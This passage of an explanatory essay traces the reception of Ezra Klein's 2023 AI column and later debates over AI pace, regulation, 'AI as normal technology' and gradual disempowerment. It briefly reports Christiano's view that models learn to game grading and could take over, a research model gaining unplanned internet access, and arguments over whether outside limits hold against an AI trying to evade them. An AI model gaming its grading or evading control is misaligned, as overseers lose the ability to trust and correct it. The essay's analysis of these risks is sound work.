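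The open letter resembles the column more closely. Its signatories described an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators can understand, and asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Some had probably read Klein, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he inspired the letter, since he was quoting Grace, who had argued for slowing down in 2022.

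Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, supported the letter that week because the pace of change might "overtake our collective ability to process it". This is almost exactly Klein's claim about pace. Yet the only work by Klein he mentions is the February column, which he cites for its argument that business models matter more than speed. Newton reached the conclusion of "This Changes Everything" within three weeks of its publication without mentioning it, which suggests that the idea was already common among people who followed the subject.

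The people who signed the extinction statement in May also knew about the danger without Klein's column. They included Altman, as Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) notes, and the OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Their signatures made Klein's reporting more credible, because he had described fears that developers shared with him in conversation, and some of the most prominent developers had now expressed those fears publicly.

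A few invitations to speak can be linked to Klein's writing with more confidence. *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023), an episode of the Times technology podcast Hard Fork, presents him as someone who had spent years talking to AI researchers. *Ezra Klein with Willy Walker on AI*, an announcement from the Sun Valley Writers' Conference (SVWC), is built around his phrase about a "potentially brief interregnum" before change becomes unsafe. He had become a public authority on AI, as much because of his podcast and his employer's reach as because of any single column.

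### Public opinion and Congress

Many Americans were worried about AI before Klein's column appeared. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 adults how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Fifty-five percent were very or somewhat worried, up from 44 percent in 2015. Forty-one percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and only 9 percent expected the reverse. The column came too late to explain the increase in worry, and some of that increase may come from the questionnaire, because Monmouth had added questions about AI that could have primed people to worry.

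The timing of a change in the Pew Research Center's polls is more suggestive. The share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. Everything in the table above happened between the last two polls, but so did the spread of ChatGPT through schools and offices. The 14-point rise represents roughly 36 million adults. The Times had fewer than 10 million subscribers, so even if all of them had lived in America, read the column and changed their minds, they would account for little more than a quarter of the increase. Klein could have reached more people indirectly, through writers such as McKibben, but no poll measured that.

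Klein doubted that public attention leads to laws. In July he told 80,000 Hours that interest in AI had fallen since the spring, and that a heated public argument often makes legislation harder. He said about seven people end up mattering on any issue. He expected Congress to act only after something went badly wrong, and then to use whatever ideas were available from people it trusted.

No legislator or official was among the writers, readers and broadcasters who took up the column. If Klein influenced any policymakers, he may have done so in person. He said he had been around conversations in which people warned Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that explainable AI might prove impossible. Schumer still included explainability in the framework he announced in June 2023. He called it "SAFE Innovation", and Klein took the name as a sign that Schumer worried more about stifling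 the technology than about its dangers.

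## How has the argument fared since, and what does Klein say now?

Klein's claim that AI systems were improving quickly has held up. One example is progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. Eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to figures from the organiser, ARC Prize, that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

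That score may overstate the models' ability, because a company can prepare its models for a test whose format everyone knows. Open problems in mathematics are harder to prepare for. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

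AI systems have changed more than the world has. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). This gap could arise if, for example, writing code makes up 36 percent of the work behind a release. Writing it 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by about 30 percent. Even writing it instantly would raise them by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Releases could rise further if AI also took over those steps.

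### Promises and pauses

Governments have responded, but mostly by seeking voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed one such set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). That deadline is three months after the accord, which is quick for a government, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired.

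Britain is moving more slowly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. If he is right, a compact that countries have yet to negotiate could easily come too late, which is the mismatch Klein described in 2023.

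Neither plan limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and no binding agreement to slow it appears to exist as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a slowdown was OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It shows that a competing company will sometimes stop without being forced to. But an eleven-day delay did OpenAI little harm, and no rival had to stop too, so the pause is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year.

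The race that Klein blamed in 2023 is now part of official rhetoric. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated public discussion of AI at least once a year since the open letter of 2023. The triggers in September 2026 were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. So far, these alarms have led more readily to promises than to obligations. Sinha thinks that talk of rogue minds misdirects the law as badly as utopian hype does.

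### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, is the best-developed alternative to Klein's account of pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They reach this conclusion by dividing progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In adoption, people decide to use a product and learn how. Diffusion, in their narrower sense, then requires organisations, laws and customs to change around the product. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Self-driving cars took decades partly because the systems had to learn on real roads, where nobody could let them fail freely.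 Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that societies have many chances to shape AI after a laboratory has built it, so people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development". Klein judged the danger by how fast AI was improving, and they think he focused on the wrong stage.

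In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan reported that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, which implies that AI made each hour in which it was used about 25 percent more productive, and that the overall gain was small because people used it for so few hours. These figures come from the early years of chatbots and are surely too low now, but the study of programmers found the same gap between using AI and getting more out of it. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), goes further and calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

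In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on the slow timetable. They recommend reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, the ability to absorb harms that nobody predicted. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they mean that laws against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would be premature, since lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. Those laws would presumably include a law enforcing a slowdown.

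Rapid progress in the laboratory does not refute any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing product should not make anyone more sympathetic to it. That is consistent, but it also means that evidence about capability can hardly ever count against them. Such evidence can, however, test their two predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs the giver money but is not necessarily against their interests, so the finding does not strictly contradict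 the prediction, though it makes the prediction look much less safe.

### Risks that need not wait for diffusion

The argument from slow diffusion assumes that AI does harm when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. That is reasonable for lost jobs or bad medical advice, but less so for a system that escapes control. The model whose internet access led OpenAI to pause was a research model. One could call testing inside a company deployment, but it begins before the slow institutions outside the company have any say.

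Paul Christiano, whose forecast Klein quoted in 2023, fears harm of this kind. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia. He argued that training rewards models for high scores, and that models learn to game the grading instead of helping people. A ten-year delay in adopting AI in hospitals and courts would not protect against a takeover if a few laboratories already ran systems capable of one.

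Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The disagreement with Christiano is largely about whether those limits would hold against a system that was trying to get around them. Christiano did not say how high a "high risk" is. Three years without a disaster would count against him, but not decisively, because a high risk often doesn't lead to harm.

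The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, disputes the slow timetable on different grounds, arguing that if AI can learn to do everything a person does, including managing other AIs, it will also take over the human steps that now hold it back. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. This would lift the limit on software releases, at least for the steps that consist of work. Other steps exist because a person must take responsibility, as when a regulator approves a drug, and better AI would not remove those unless people agreed to it.

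Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that automates AI research. He added that no single achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The fullest restatement came in November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place people on a chart with two axes, according to how seriously each person takes AI's power and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. The three write that some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down,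 score the same way. People who defend existing professions and rules score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials take years, even if enthusiasts say AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and they ask how to speed up drug testing without making it unsafe. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Proofs are much easier to check than research agendas, so OpenAI's success in mathematics may make AI seem closer to running science by itself than it is.

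Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their emphasis since 2025, when they wrote that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions. The new statement says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change" and that slowing the pace can buy valuable time. They still reject a slowdown as the main defence, but they are now close to Klein on adaptation, which he raised in 2023 without saying what it would involve.

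### Klein's search for a way to adapt

Klein had not found an answer by March 2025, when he released "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. Klein pressed Buchanan on how little the administration had planned for AI disrupting work, and said that nobody was prepared partly because nobody knew what preparing would mean.

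Klein told listeners that people kept coming to him to say that AGI was close. People in the industry had been saying so for years, which makes their confidence a poor guide to dates, and the term is so loosely defined that two people could agree AGI was close while expecting different things. Klein's own experience was better evidence because it did not depend on anyone's forecast. An AI research tool had taken minutes to write a report that he judged at least as good as the median of what his teams could produce in days. This example covers only one kind of report, so it does not show that AI can do every mental task.

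In December 2025, Klein appeared on the podcast The Last Invention to discuss what role government should play in shaping AI (*Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.*, 2025). The episode notes pointed listeners to "This Changes Everything", nearly three years after the Times published it.

By May 2026 Klein had come closer to proposing a programme. In his column "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands", he complained that public debate was almost entirely about preventing harm. He argued that AI would not automatically benefit the public, and that governments would have to invest in data, financing and computing power to make it do so. This account comes from a summary that the AI model Claude wrote for a blog post, *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026). Klein took AI's presence as given and asked whom it would serve, the question that had bothered him about Microsoft's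 chatbot in February 2023.

Another 2026 column, "I Saw Something New in San Francisco", was less hopeful. Klein had noticed the technology changing on earlier visits, but this time he noticed "how the people were being changed by the technology", and he worried that they were handing their thinking over to it. *Dear Ezra Klein*, an open letter in the newsletter Mind Revolution, welcomed the column but said that the people he had talked to in San Francisco were overlooking AI's effect on feelings. According to the letter, people now use AI to write apologies and love letters expressing emotions they have not bothered to feel. The letter offers little evidence of how common this is, but the change it describes does not depend on further progress in AI, because existing models can already write a love letter.

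### Whom should Klein believe?

In early October 2026 Klein interviewed David Robinson, who had led the team at OpenAI that documented its models' safety and had just resigned. Robinson wanted governments to regulate advanced AI as strictly as nuclear power or aviation. That week Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, had been asking which sources on AI anyone should trust. In his article there, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he observed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, three overlapping movements with a strong interest in AI risk, are everywhere among both the people who build AI and those who warn about it.

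This matters for Klein's method because he has learned much of what he knows about AI from such people since 2018. If builders and critics share a worldview, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Marshall still accepted in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that the risks might be real, and he admitted that he was not sure who the reliable narrators were.

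He thought Robinson came close. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson came from outside that world and was sceptical of predictions of both triumph and doom when he joined OpenAI in 2023. Three years later he could no longer rule out catastrophe. Marshall suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs its assumptions, and he heard some of them when Robinson and Klein talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". He still recommended the interview and thought strict regulation was eminently reasonable, because reckless laboratories would justify it even if the technology were not inherently dangerous. By that argument, Klein's readers can support regulation without deciding whether to believe his sources about extinction.

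### From speed to comprehension

On 18 October 2026 the Times published Klein's column "Would You Press This Button?". The fullest account of it is in a reply, *Would I Press the AI Button?*, by Fondacaro (2026), who works in law and psychology. Klein imagines a button that would make a country richer than ever, with new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In return, China would race so far ahead that the country's people would barely understand the world they lived in, and they could never take back control. China stands for AI in the parable. Klein is inclined not to press the button. He draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who holds that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort. Klein writes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

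Klein calls the process he fears gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small handovers of decisions to AI. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers saves money, and a rival that refuses loses customers until it does the same. Taking the decisions back would mean losing customers again, so these choices become hard to reverse. The idea reached a wider audience the next day, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* presented it as a problem that researchers want people to prepare for now.

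This argument depends much less on speed than the 2023 column did. Handovers could take forty years and still leave people without control, so slow diffusion doesn't answer it. A deliberate slowdown would answer it only if people used the time to decide which powers to keep. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people in a slow-diffusion future to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. Klein asks whether those people would understand enough to actually control it.

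His main example is his father, a mathematician, who saw OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once, and a new Association for Human Mathematics answered that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Klein acknowledges that he could never follow his father's work and that he uses air conditioning without knowing how it functions. But he thinks it is new that there may be no human who understands the frontier, and he considers control inseparable from understanding.

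Fondacaro denies this. He argues that people control MRI scanners through licensing, liability, professional norms and trust in others, not by understanding the physics. In his view, most people have always lived among forces they neither understood nor directed, and their sense of autonomy depends on having a real say at work, in health care and in public institutions. He also thinks experts can learn from a machine that surpasses them. A study of more than 5.8 million professional moves in the board game Go found that human play improved and became more inventive after AI overtook the best players.

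He is right that control is collective. But the institutions that license a scanner rely on physicists who understand it, and if no expert understood a system, the regulator would have to trust its maker or another AI. Mathematics has a partial solution. OpenAI put its proof of the local smoothing conjecture into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people can be sure the theorem is true even if they cannot follow the argument. No such checker exists for a prison sentence or a national budget, where people disagree about what a correct answer would be. The Go study does not solve this problem, because the improved players are still weaker than the machine, and nobody has to put a Go program in charge of anything.

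Fondacaro's other criticism is harder to answer. In Klein's account, competition drives the handovers, but Fondacaro says Klein never examines the markets that produce it. If firms give up decisions because they would otherwise go under, then rules that limit who may delegate what and bind every competitor would do more than better understanding of the machines. But a country that adopted such rules alone would fear losing to one that did not, a difficulty Klein identified in 2023.
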